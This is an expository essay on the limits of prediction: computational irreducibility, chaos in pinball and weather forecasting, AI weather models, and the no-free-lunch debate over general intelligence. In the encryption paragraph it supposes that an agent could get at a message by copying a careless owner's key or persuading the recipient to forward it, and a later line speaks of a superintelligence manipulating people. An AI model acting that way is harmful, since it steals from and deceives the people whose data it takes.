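Kolmogorov complexity does not count running time, so it describes what an observer with unlimited time could do. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) study what an observer with a limited computing budget can learn from data. One example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string. If the generator is good, no reasonably fast algorithm without the seed can tell its output from coin tosses appreciably better than by guessing. Cryptographers believe that such generators exist but have not proved it.

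Suppose a generator of this kind turns a 256-bit seed into a billion bits. Someone who knows the seed can predict every bit. A fast observer without it can do no better than give each bit a probability of one half, for a total log loss of a billion bits. An observer with unlimited time could test all 2²⁵⁶ seeds (about 10⁷⁷) against the start of the string, find the right one, and predict the rest, for a total log loss of only about 256 bits. How random the string looks therefore depends on the observer's knowledge and available computation.

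Finzi and colleagues take the shortest description of the data that an observer can use within its compute budget, and divide it into two parts. The first is a model, whose length is the data's epiplexity, or the structure this observer can learn. The second is the information still needed to specify the data given the model. Its expected length is the time-bounded entropy, which is noise to this observer. A rough way to estimate epiplexity is to train a neural network on the data and measure the area between its loss curve and its final loss. The loss never falls on pseudorandom bits, so the area is close to zero.

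An observer with limited time may even need a longer model than the rule that produced the data. In Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton with a very simple rule, small patterns move across the grid and collide in regular ways. An observer with unlimited time needs only the rule, because it can run every step, but one with less time does better by also learning which kinds of object appear and how they behave. Finzi and colleagues give a similar explanation of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games from their rules and its own play, without human examples. The rules are short, but the resulting network is large and plays better than any person. A mind that can't run a process to the end may still learn a great deal about it.

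### The halting problem

Some questions are beyond any computing budget. The best known is Turing's halting problem.

Suppose a program H could always determine whether a given program will stop on a given input. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of any program, uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will run forever. H is wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

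A set of questions is undecidable if no single program can answer all of them correctly. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2006) explain in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that universal automata lead to such questions. For example, no program can tell, for every starting row of rule 110, whether the row will ever settle into a quiescent state.

Irreducibility concerns how much computation an answer takes, while undecidability means that no general method exists, however much computation is available. The color of rule 30's middle cell in row 10³⁰ is decidable, because anyone with enough time could run the rule that far. The direct method would need about 10⁶⁰ updates, so in practice nobody will find out unless there is a shortcut. The halting problem is undecidable, but an engineer who only needs to know whether a program will finish within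 an hour can run it for an hour.

Israeli and Goldenfeld use the two terms interchangeably because they define irreducibility by what a system does in the limit of infinite time. This definition is precise, but it doesn't cover the questions about finite times that forecasters usually ask.

### How much anyone has proved

Some problems provably have no fast method. In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that for almost any time limit, a computer can solve some problems within the limit but not in substantially less time. Rule 110 can imitate any computer, so a method that could jump far ahead from every starting row would also give shortcuts for these problems, provided the imitation isn't too slow. This strongly supports Wolfram's general idea, but it rules out only a shortcut that works from every starting row, and a particular row may still have one.

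Nobody has a proof of this kind for rule 30 started from one black cell. Wolfram strongly suspects that it is irreducible, but explains that it is very hard to prove how much work a computation needs at minimum. Nearly all the known lower bounds are weak because they only count the time needed to read the input. For the millionth cell, the true minimum could lie anywhere between the time to read 20 binary digits and the trillion updates that the direct method takes.

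Mathematicians have found unexpected shortcuts before. In 1995, Simon Plouffe discovered a way to find a digit of π without computing all the earlier ones, which people had assumed was impossible. Another of Wolfram's examples is the powers of 3. Their base-6 digits form a complicated pattern that follows a cellular automaton rule. Running the rule gives the powers one at a time, but repeated squaring reaches the millionth power in 25 multiplications instead of a million.

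In *P vs. NP and the Difficulty of Computation* (2026), Wolfram finds exact minimum running times by examining every Turing machine (a simple model of a computer) up to a certain size. A larger machine might be faster, so these minimums hold only for machines up to that size.

There is also no agreed definition of irreducibility. Israeli and Goldenfeld call Wolfram's definition "somewhat loose", because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer, or how large a saving has to be before a system counts as reducible. For example, a method that computed rule 30's nth middle cell in n^1.5 steps would need a billion steps for the millionth cell instead of a trillion. Wolfram's prize question would remain open, because the question is whether the cell can be computed in fewer than about n steps, which here is a million. He admits that his choice of n as the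 threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram also holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that people can predict with limited effort. He thinks science works by finding these pockets, and that a neural network that predicts protein shapes has probably found some that scientists did not know about.

Even rule 30 has such pockets. The Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler project proves that in every even-numbered row after row 0, a white triangle begins one cell inside the pattern's right-hand edge, and that the triangle's width depends only on how many times 2 divides the row number. The triangle is two cells wide in row 2 and three in row 4. Both 64 and one million are divisible by 2 exactly six times, so running the rule for 64 rows gives the triangle's width in row one million, though this does not help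 with the middle column.

The most systematic search for pockets covers all 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for coarse-grained versions of each rule. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and replaced each block with one symbol, using the same symbol for at least two different blocks so that some detail was lost. They then looked for a new rule that would update the symbols directly. For every starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then coarse-graining had to give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and running the new rule for one step.

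Rule 146, for example, makes a cell black only when the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, and the resulting patterns look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three, counting a block as black only if all three of its cells were black. These blocks obey rule 128, under which a cell is black only if all three cells above it are black. This works because in rule 146, three black cells in a row can appear only beneath five black cells in a row. Solid black runs therefore lose one cell at each end per step. A run of 63 shrinks to three after 30 steps, whatever the rest of the row contains.

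Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grained versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and the versions of them with left and right swapped, black and white swapped, or both. Rule 154 behaves fairly simply. Israeli and Goldenfeld suspected that they had failed on these 16 for lack of computing power.

The figure of 240 makes irreducible systems look more predictable than the experiments showed. Many of the 256 rules are simple to begin with, and a coarse-grained version counted even if it was almost as complicated as the original. One version of rule 110 groups cells into blocks of six and reduces the 64 possible blocks to 63 symbols. Another leads to rule 0, which turns every cell white in one step, but it works only because the sequence 01010 can never appear in rule 110 after the starting row. That prediction is correct but not very useful. Rule 110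 was also the only one of the 256 that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be provably irreducible. The coarse-grained version of rule 146 is much more informative, but nobody had proved that rule 146 is irreducible.

Their 2006 paper has a better example, a universal automaton with 14 possible states per cell. Its designers had left part of the rule unspecified, so Israeli and Goldenfeld kept cells unchanged wherever the rule didn't specify what to do. They then found a simplified version with four symbols that never change, which tracks three kinds of lasting structure and ignores everything else. So a system can be universal and still have large-scale features that are easy to predict.

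*An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata* (Song and Grochow, 2020) extended the original search for coarse-grainings of one of the 256 rules into another from blocks of four cells to blocks of seven. It found 56 new ones, all with blocks of five or six. Israeli and Goldenfeld argue that almost every automaton has a coarse-grained version at a large enough scale, because the table of results for large blocks, though enormous, still comes from the same short rule and so has a great deal of structure. They have numerical evidence for this but no proof.

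### What an agent needs to know

An agent seldom needs to know the complete state of a system. *Prediction* (2010) points out that nobody can predict the path of any one of the roughly 10²⁵ air molecules in an office beyond a few collisions. But someone deciding whether to open a window needs to know only the temperature.

Wolfram anticipates this reply. He accepts that much of science and technology deals only with reducible things, but says that we often can't avoid questions about irreducible ones in nature. He adds that a goal such as reversing aging may take an irreducible number of steps to reach, however good the researcher is.

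If a process has no shortcut, the speed of each step matters. A row of lamps that follows rule 30 and updates once a second would take more than eleven days to reach row one million of the pattern. A laptop can find the same row within minutes because it takes the same steps much faster. A person with a pencil who filled in one cell a second would need over 30,000 years. People can use laptops too, but work that nobody can shorten favors whoever computes fastest. Irreducibility is therefore a poor reason to expect machines to fall behind people.

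The lack of a shortcut for breaking encryption would be a serious obstacle to any mind. If pseudorandom generators are as strong as cryptographers believe, no intelligence with a realistic amount of computing power could recover a well-chosen 256-bit key from the generator's output alone. But an agent that wants to read a message could instead copy the key from a careless owner's computer or persuade the recipient to forward the message.

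## The case that chaos sets a horizon, and the test of the weather

A laptop can run rule 30 without error because the starting row, a single black cell, is known exactly. Nobody knows the starting state of a real physical system exactly, and in a chaotic system, small errors in that state grow exponentially. The prediction horizon is the time after which these errors are so large that forecasts of the system's exact state are useless. Faster computers do little to extend it because the errors come from measurement.

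Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos limits how well any intelligence can do some tasks. They wrote the paper for AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. They imagine a superintelligence with unlimited computing power and memory that still has to obey the laws of physics. It could have little advantage over humans at a task because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because even a superintelligence would do it badly. Heninger and Johnson think the second reason applies to long-range prediction of chaotic systems.

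In 1814, Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote that an intelligence that knew every force and the position of every atom could calculate the whole future. Heninger and Johnson reply that even if exact knowledge would allow this, approximate knowledge of a chaotic system gives approximately correct forecasts only for a short time. Some error always remains because instruments have finite precision, computers round their numbers, outside forces disturb the system, and heat and quantum effects add noise at small scales.

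### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) analyzes a simplified game. Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. The player tries to keep the ball between the disks for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between any two disks is 5 cm. An error in the ball's path grows as follows.

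1. Suppose the ball is heading for a point a distance b to one side of a disk's center. It hits the disk at an angle θ from head-on, where b = R sin θ.
2. Now shift the path sideways by a tiny distance db. The angle changes by dθ = db/(R cos θ), which is at least db/R because cos θ is never more than 1.
3. A ball bounces off at the same angle at which it arrives, so changing that angle by dθ turns the outgoing path by 2dθ.
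4. The ball travels at least a distance L to the next disk. By then, the original path and the shifted one are at least 2L dθ apart, which is at least (2L/R) × db.

With these measurements, 2L/R is 5, so the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce.

Suppose the player can place the ball to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ meters. After eight bounces, the error is at least 0.04 mm, which is less than the width of a typical hair. After 12 bounces, it is at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ meters, or 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so a ball that should hit the middle of a disk might miss it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the game beyond 12 bounces.

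Better precision helps very little. If the error starts at e and the player can tolerate an error of E, the number of predictable bounces is at most log(E/e)/log 5. Making e ten times smaller adds log 10/log 5, or about 1.4 bounces. Predicting each further bounce takes another 2.3 bits of information about where the ball started.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
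|---|---|
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| Width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) | 11.9 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ m | 21.9 |

If a person can place the ball to within 0.1 mm, a machine that places it a million times more precisely could therefore predict less than four times as far ahead.

Heninger treats an atom's width as a fundamental limit because of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which pinning down an object's position makes its velocity less certain. But this effect is tiny for heavy objects. For a steel pinball of about 80 grams, the principle alone would allow a precision of around 10⁻¹⁷ meters, enough to predict about 22 bounces. The constant jostling of the atoms in the ball and the disks is a better reason to expect a limit near an atom's width. This correction barely weakens the argument, because making the measurement ten million times more precise adds only ten bounces.

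Some people are nevertheless much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals avoid the chaotic parts of the table. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a high-scoring ramp that returns it to the flippers, and repeat.

Heninger and Johnson also accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path is not. An arcade owner can't predict how one game will go but can estimate how long the average game lasts. In more complicated systems, the statistics may change unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

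Heninger and Johnson suspect that the human brain is partly chaotic. Single neurons can behave chaotically in some conditions, but nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic-scale noise into differences in behavior. If it does, even a superintelligence might find people hard to predict and therefore hard to manipulate. Heninger and Johnson also think chaos could make a brain much harder to emulate on a computer. Engineers would like to describe each neuron by a few variables, but if the neuron is chaotic, that description may not be accurate enough, and they might have to model its proteins or even its atoms.

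Weather forecasters have the same problem with clouds, which are chaotic and too small for a global model to represent one by one. Forecasters also check their predictions against the real weather every day, so weather forecasting is the best-measured test of how chaos affects prediction.

### Where the two-week limit came from

Meteorologists have long held that nobody can forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. This limit comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and others, though people often credit it to Edward Lorenz, a founder of chaos theory. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* traces the figure to experiments with several early computer models, particularly one by Yale Mintz and Akio Arakawa in which small errors doubled every five days.

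At that rate, an error grows about sevenfold in two weeks. If a forecast starts with an error one-seventh as large as the difference between the weather on two unrelated days, by then it is no better than a random day's weather.

Other researchers got different figures. In another model of the period, errors took six or seven days to double. In 1969, Lorenz estimated the limit at "perhaps three weeks" and warned that he could not rigorously defend his assumptions. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* concludes that the two-week figure was a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models rather than a consequence of fundamental physics.

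If errors always doubled every five days, halving the starting error would always extend the forecast by another five days, so a doubling time alone sets no final limit. But Lorenz also proposed a mechanism that would set one. Errors in small features such as clouds grow much faster than errors in large ones such as storm systems, and they spread to the large features. Finer measurements remove errors only at small scales, where new ones grow back quickly, so each improvement adds less time than the one before. Suppose the first improvement adds seven days and each later one adds half as much as the last. The total, 7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + …, never exceeds 14 days, however fine the measurements become.

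Some meteorologists reserve the term "butterfly effect" for this mechanism. It would set a stricter limit than the one in pinball, where enough extra precision always makes another bounce predictable, until precision reaches its physical limit.

Selz and Craig's *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026) describes how the butterfly effect unfolds in detailed simulations. Within 6 to 12 hours, tiny errors completely rearrange the clouds in stormy regions. The errors then spread and grow until, after about two weeks, they affect even the largest weather patterns. But today's forecasts go wrong because they start with large errors in the positions and strengths of whole weather systems. Selz and Craig estimate that the butterfly effect would take over if these starting errors fell to about 10% of their current size.

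### Forty years of records instead of 10³⁰

Another supposed limit was on how much anyone could learn from past weather. One way to forecast without physics is to find a past day that closely resembles today and see what happened next. Lorenz tried this and found no close matches. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) recall a later estimate that forecasters would need about 10³⁰ years of records to find one.

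Such a number could arise if two days count as a match only when they agree on 33 independent features of the weather, each with a one-in-ten chance of agreement. A match for today would then occur about once in 10³³ days, or roughly 3 × 10³⁰ years.

AI weather models use about 40 years of records. A neural network takes in the state of the atmosphere and predicts its state a number of hours later, usually 6 to 24. The model then uses that prediction as its next input, and repeats this for as many days as the forecaster wants. Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that these models outperform the best physics-based ones on a wide range of common measures, with a tiny fraction of the computation. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that AI models now rival physics-based ones at ranges from a few hours to about a month.

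The estimate of 10³⁰ years was a poor guide to AI because it applies to a method that can use a past day only if the whole weather map that day was nearly identical to today's. A neural network can instead learn a rule for how the atmosphere changes over a few hours, because similar states usually change in similar ways over so short a time. It can also apply what it learned about storms in one region to storms in another.

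But the models rely on physics-based modelling as well as observations. Most of them train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a physics-based model, and they generally get their starting states from similar systems. Beucler and colleagues add that AI models can do worse than physics-based ones on record-breaking extremes, which are by definition absent from the records.

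### Thirty days of skill, with hindsight

Learning from 40 years of records did not by itself push the horizon past two weeks. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, argue that the horizon may be much further away than most meteorologists think. They used GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, to look for the starting state that would have given the best forecast. They ran GraphCast from ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere, compared the forecast with the weather that followed, and calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error. Then they adjusted the starting state to reduce the error and repeated the process, gradually extending it to longer forecasts.

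They did this for two start times on every day of 2020, 732 in all. At ten days, the average squared error fell by 86%, and the improvement was at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the start times, they fitted the starting state to 32 days of weather. Meteorologists often measure skill by how well the predicted departures from normal weather correlate with the real ones, and treat a correlation of 0.6 as the minimum for a useful forecast. The correlation for these forecasts stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and they were still detectably better than the unadjusted forecasts at 33 days.

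But Vonich and Hakim chose the starting states knowing the outcome, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The same thing is possible in pinball. If someone films 12 bounces, they can work out the ball's starting position to within about an atom's width, because only a tiny range of positions fits the film. A simulation from that position will reproduce all 12 bounces, although no player could have predicted them.

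Vonich and Hakim's results relied heavily on hindsight. Adding the average of their 732 adjustments to every starting state cut the error by only 1–2%, so nearly all the benefit came from adjustments that suited one particular start time. The longest forecasts needed adjustments too fine for the usual 32-bit numbers. Small errors in GraphCast double about once a day, so an error that takes 30 days to reach a given size must start roughly a billion times smaller, far below what anyone can measure in the atmosphere.

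The adjusted starting states might also have been correcting for flaws in GraphCast itself. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave them to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The average reduction in its error peaked at 21% on day four, when GraphCast's error fell by 62%, and some of its forecasts got worse. The test is slightly biased against the adjustments, because Pangu-Weather cannot take in all the information they contain, but it suggests that many of them worked only in GraphCast.

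A few months later, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, left the starting state alone and adjusted the model. For each of 36 start times from 2017, they fitted a small correction to GraphCast's internal parameters. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got by adjusting the starting state. So a large improvement from adjusting the starting state does not show that the adjusted state is closer to the truth.

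They then adjusted both together, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved Pangu-Weather's forecast as well as GraphCast's. With this rule, the new starting states cut GraphCast's average error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%, compared with 79% and 14% without it. A starting state that improves both models' forecasts is more likely to be a real improvement, though the models could share faults. Vonich and Hakim now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result shows a longer limit in the atmosphere itself, because they can't separate real skill from overfitting.

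Their original argument still has some force. The version of GraphCast they used has grid squares about 100 km across, so it cannot represent a single thunderstorm. If errors from thunderstorms inevitably ruin large-scale forecasts within two weeks, it is surprising that any starting state on so coarse a grid could follow the real weather for a month. Vonich and Hakim suggested that small-scale errors may only weakly affect larger scales. But the fitted adjustments, which cover millions of numbers, may instead have compensated for the thunderstorms' effects.

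### The missing butterfly effect

AI models don't reproduce the butterfly effect properly, which is another reason to doubt that GraphCast can measure the atmosphere's horizon. Selz and Craig tested six models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. For each, they compared five forecasts whose starting states differed by a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty. In a detailed physics-based model, such differences grow very quickly at first. Some of the AI models showed no rapid early growth, as if the atmosphere's predictability had no final limit. Others did, but because of numerical noise, and for some models the result depended on which kind of processor ran them.

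In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) examined four newer models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors moved to larger scales over time in all four, as they should, but they conclude that the models struggle to reproduce the rapid early growth at small scales. The evidence for this is limited, because at scales of about 400 km only one model, NeuralGCM-ENS, started with differences small enough to grow much, and these didn't grow as expected. The differences in the other three were already close to their maximum at the start. All the forecasts also began on the same day, 26 June 2021, which Selz and Craig had used too.

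Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the cause is coarse-graining in the training data. ERA5 leaves out most small, fast features, and a model that moves forward 24 hours at a time skips what happens in between. They argue that this is also why the forecasts are so good. The model learns how clouds affect large weather systems on average, without having to follow the fast-growing errors in the clouds.

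They tested the idea on the Lorenz 96 equations, in which 8 slow variables stand for large-scale weather and 256 fast ones stand for small-scale features. They trained networks of identical design on different amounts of detail. Networks trained on only the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but showed no butterfly effect. Networks trained on all 264 variables at every time step showed a very similar effect to the butterfly effect, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

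Pangu-Weather shows a similar pattern. It comes in four versions, which forecast in steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that the 24-hour version stayed useful for 9.3 days and the one-hour version for 2.0 days. Small errors also grew much faster in the one-hour version, more like they do in a physics-based model.

This result may have a simpler explanation. The one-hour version has to run 24 times to cover a day, so its mistakes have more chances to build up, and its designers meant it only to fill in the hours between longer steps. It also produced unrealistic amounts of small-scale variation. Hassanzadeh and colleagues do not claim that its fast error growth is the real butterfly effect. The Lorenz 96 experiments are better evidence, because some of the networks differed only in whether they were given the fast variables.

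Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained networks to run the weather backwards. Ordinary physics-based simulations fail badly at this because friction and mixing smooth out differences as time goes forward, so tiny errors grow rapidly in reverse. Yet a network trained on ERA5 could usefully reconstruct the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with forecasting it up to 9.1 days ahead. The network had evidently learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere, and that system's horizon may be much longer than the atmosphere's.

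These results also weaken Heninger and Johnson's suggestion that if a neuron is chaotic, no simplified model of it will be good enough for emulating a brain. Clouds are chaotic too, but models that leave out their details can forecast large weather systems for more than a week, so chaos in the parts does not rule out a good simplified model of the whole. No one knows whether a brain resembles the atmosphere in this respect.

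### How much further forecasts can go

AI models have overturned the estimate of how many years of records a forecaster needs. But errors still grow exponentially, and nobody has used an AI model to forecast the exact state of the weather a month ahead without already knowing the outcome.

Forecasters could still gain several days without breaking the two-week limit. In 2019, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues gave two leading physics-based models near-perfect starting data for a cold spell in northern Europe and heavy rain in China. Lab Manager's *Predictability Limit* reported that the forecasts were reasonably accurate for up to about two weeks. Zhang's team estimated that making starting errors ten times smaller than today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics from roughly ten days to about 15. If errors always doubled every five days, that improvement would add almost 17 days.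 The smaller estimated gain of about five days fits Lorenz's proposal that smaller errors grow faster.

Other estimates are longer. Vonich and Hakim cite simulations in which tiny errors took 17 days to reach their full size outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. Physics World reports that a team from the University of Miami and a US government-backed research institute puts the limit at around 129 days. The main disagreement is about how strongly small-scale errors affect large weather patterns. If the effect is strong, past some point even enormous improvements in measurement will extend forecasts by only hours. If it is weak, each tenfold improvement could keep adding several days, much as it keeps adding predictable bounces in pinball.

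Forecasters can also predict less detail. In *S2S-JEPA*, Dong and Mengaldo (2026) note that AI weather models get worse after two weeks, and attribute this largely to training them to predict fine details that are no longer predictable by then. They trained a model to forecast only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It performed about as well as the leading physics-based system, which combines many forecasts, and beat it on several measures in forecasts five to six weeks ahead.

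## The case that no learner can be good at everything

AI weather models can learn from forty years of records because tomorrow's atmosphere follows the same physics as yesterday's. The no-free-lunch theorems apply when a learner cannot rely on any such connection between old cases and new ones. They show that all learning methods perform equally when averaged uniformly over all possible problems, as do all search methods. The physicist David Wolpert published the learning theorem in 1996, and he and William Macready published the search theorem in 1997. Several prominent AI researchers have since used these results to argue that general intelligence does not exist.

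### Three mushrooms and eight possibilities

Suppose an island has three kinds of mushroom, A, B and C, and each kind is either safe (0) or poisonous (1). There are 2³ = 8 possible sets of labels. Two foragers learn the labels for A and B and then have to guess the label for C. One expects C to be the same as B, and the other expects the opposite.

| A | B | C | "Same as B" | "Opposite of B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
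| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each forager is right for four of the eight sets of labels, and every other rule does equally well. Whatever the labels of A and B, exactly two of the eight sets fit them, and C is safe in one and poisonous in the other. If all eight sets are equally likely, any guess about C is right half the time.

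Wolpert proved that the same thing happens with any finite number of cases. His theorem counts only accuracy on cases outside the training data, since a learner could otherwise gain by memorising. With two possible labels, every learner averages 50% on the unseen cases, and more data doesn't help. If the island had 1,000 kinds of mushroom and a forager knew the labels of 999, they would still have only a 50% chance of guessing the last one correctly.

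Goldblum and colleagues describe a related theorem that makes no assumption about how likely each problem is. For every learner, there is some problem on which it will probably do badly even though another learner would get everything right.

The search theorem works similarly. Imagine an oil company with 100 plots of land, each holding a deposit of size 1 to 10, where every combination of sizes is equally likely. The company can drill ten plots and hopes to find a deposit of size 10. Whether it drills next to its best well so far or next to its worst, its chance of success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, because the wells already drilled carry no information about the rest. Real oil fields extend under neighboring plots, so real companies do better by drilling near their successes.

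### From the theorems to the illusion of generality

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, used the theorems in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", to argue against the idea that an AI could improve itself faster and faster. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he concludes that there is no "general" intelligence, because no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. On his view, a system can be intelligent only with respect to particular problems, and the human brain is specialised for the problems of being human. A self-improving machine would then have no general intelligence that it could increase.

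Other parts of the essay do not depend on the theorems. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes Chollet's claim that the environment, not the brain, currently limits human intelligence. Whether that is true does not depend on how well learners do on average over all possible problems.

The Turing Award winner Yann LeCun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the word "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people are good at what helped their ancestors survive and bad at most other things. Their main example is chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human player ever, but he seems good only because other people are worse, and programs that are not especially hard to write play far better.

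They then sort definitions of AGI into ones that cover every computable task and ones that cover what people can do. They reject the first kind as infeasible, citing the no-free-lunch theorems, and the second as inconsistent, because human abilities are not general.

### Counting what an optic nerve could be used for

In December 2025, LeCun put numbers on this argument in a post on X. One eye sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibers. For simplicity, he treats each fiber as either on or off. A visual task, such as recognising a face, is then a function that returns yes or no for each possible pattern of signals.

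Three fibers would allow eight patterns and 2⁸ = 256 such functions, one for each of Wolfram's cellular automaton rules. Ten fibers would allow 1,024 patterns and about 10³⁰⁸ functions. A million fibers allow 2^1,000,000 patterns, a number with 301,030 digits, and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) functions.

LeCun compares this with the capacity of a brain. If a brain has 10¹⁴ connections and 32 bits can describe each one, 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits can describe them all. So a brain can represent at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) different functions, a vanishingly small share of the total. He made the same argument in an earlier interview, AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*, where he concluded that people are "ridiculously specialized".

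The arithmetic is right, but the same calculation would make anything look specialised. A computer that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe could represent at most 2^(10⁸⁰) functions, which is also a tiny share of all possible functions. By this standard, a worm, a person and that computer are all about equally far from being general.

The count also includes a great many functions that nobody could want. By the counting argument, nearly all of them are incompressible, so the shortest way to state one is essentially to list its 2^1,000,000 answers. No physical agent could use such a function, or even ask someone else to compute it. People can put far fewer tasks into words. A 1,000-page specification with 3,000 characters a page takes up about 24 million bits, so people could specify at most about 2^(24 million) tasks at that length. LeCun's limit for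 the brain is far higher. Since his figure is only an upper limit, this doesn't prove that a brain could learn all of those tasks, but the count gives no reason to think it couldn't.

LeCun replies that people feel general because they cannot imagine the tasks that are beyond them. In the interview, he gives the example of a gas, which people describe by a few numbers such as pressure and temperature. They ignore the motion of the individual molecules and call it heat. He thinks this motion may have a strong structure that people are not wired to perceive.

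People may well have blind spots of this kind, but the patterns they can't see would still exist, and a different learner might find them. The blind spots would then limit people but not necessarily machines.

### Hassabis's reply

LeCun's post was part of a public argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. LeCun had said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence was "complete BS", and Hassabis replied that he was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

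Hassabis concedes that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of problem it is learning. But he regards brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, which could in theory learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also interprets the chess example in the opposite way, finding it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess at all.

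Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they are not confusing the two ideas, because they think people have neither kind of intelligence. They doubt that the brain is even approximately a Turing machine. Even if it is, they say, people have finite memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

Hassabis's claim is too strong if he means learning from examples. A Turing machine can run any program someone gives it, but a learner has to find the right program itself. By Putnam's argument, no learner that a computer can run will manage this in every case, however much time and data it has. But Goldfeder and colleagues set a standard that no finite system could meet. A person can have general intelligence in the ordinary sense without meeting either standard.

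The no-free-lunch theorems don't apply to the universal intelligence measure either, because it gives simpler environments more weight. The weights fall so fast as complexity rises that an agent could in principle earn most of the available score while failing in nearly all environments. So the objection from Goldfeder and colleagues, that no finite system could have strong abilities in every computable environment, doesn't rule out a high score.

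### The problems on which a good learner pays

A learner can be excellent at many problems without violating the theorems, as long as it does equally badly on others. Suppose an island has 120 kinds of mushroom, each with one of two labels, and a forager learns the labels of 20 and predicts the other 100. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sets of 20 labels, and the forager can plan one full prediction for each. The forager therefore gets every prediction right for about a million of the possible complete sets of 120 labels.

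Each of these has a mirror image, with the same 20 known labels and the other 100 reversed, in which the forager gets every prediction wrong. The average over all the remaining sets of labels is exactly 50%.

Suppose the forager notices that the red mushrooms among the first 20 kinds are poisonous and the others are safe, and expects this to continue. On another possible island, the color rule holds for the 20 kinds the forager tested and fails for all the rest. A uniform average gives that island the same probability as the one where the rule always holds.

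Hardly anyone would agree that the mirror-image island is as likely as one where the color rule holds for every kind. If the forager chose the 20 kinds at random, a description of the mirror-image island has to include the color rule and a list of the kinds tested, which takes about 75 bits. If an island's probability halves with every extra bit in its description, as in Solomonoff induction, the mirror image is about 2⁷⁵, or 4 × 10²², times less likely.

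If simple patterns are even mildly more likely than others, some learners will do better than others. In the three-mushroom case, suppose "all safe" and "all poisonous" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other six sets have 1/12 each. The forager who expects C to match B is now right two-thirds of the time, and the one who expects the opposite is right one-third of the time.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2013), Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter argue that a uniform average is itself a strong assumption, because it treats the labels as random noise. They propose Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, as a bias that suits every interesting kind of problem. They describe an idealised learning algorithm, inspired by Solomonoff induction, and prove that under reasonable assumptions it performs well on all compressible problems.

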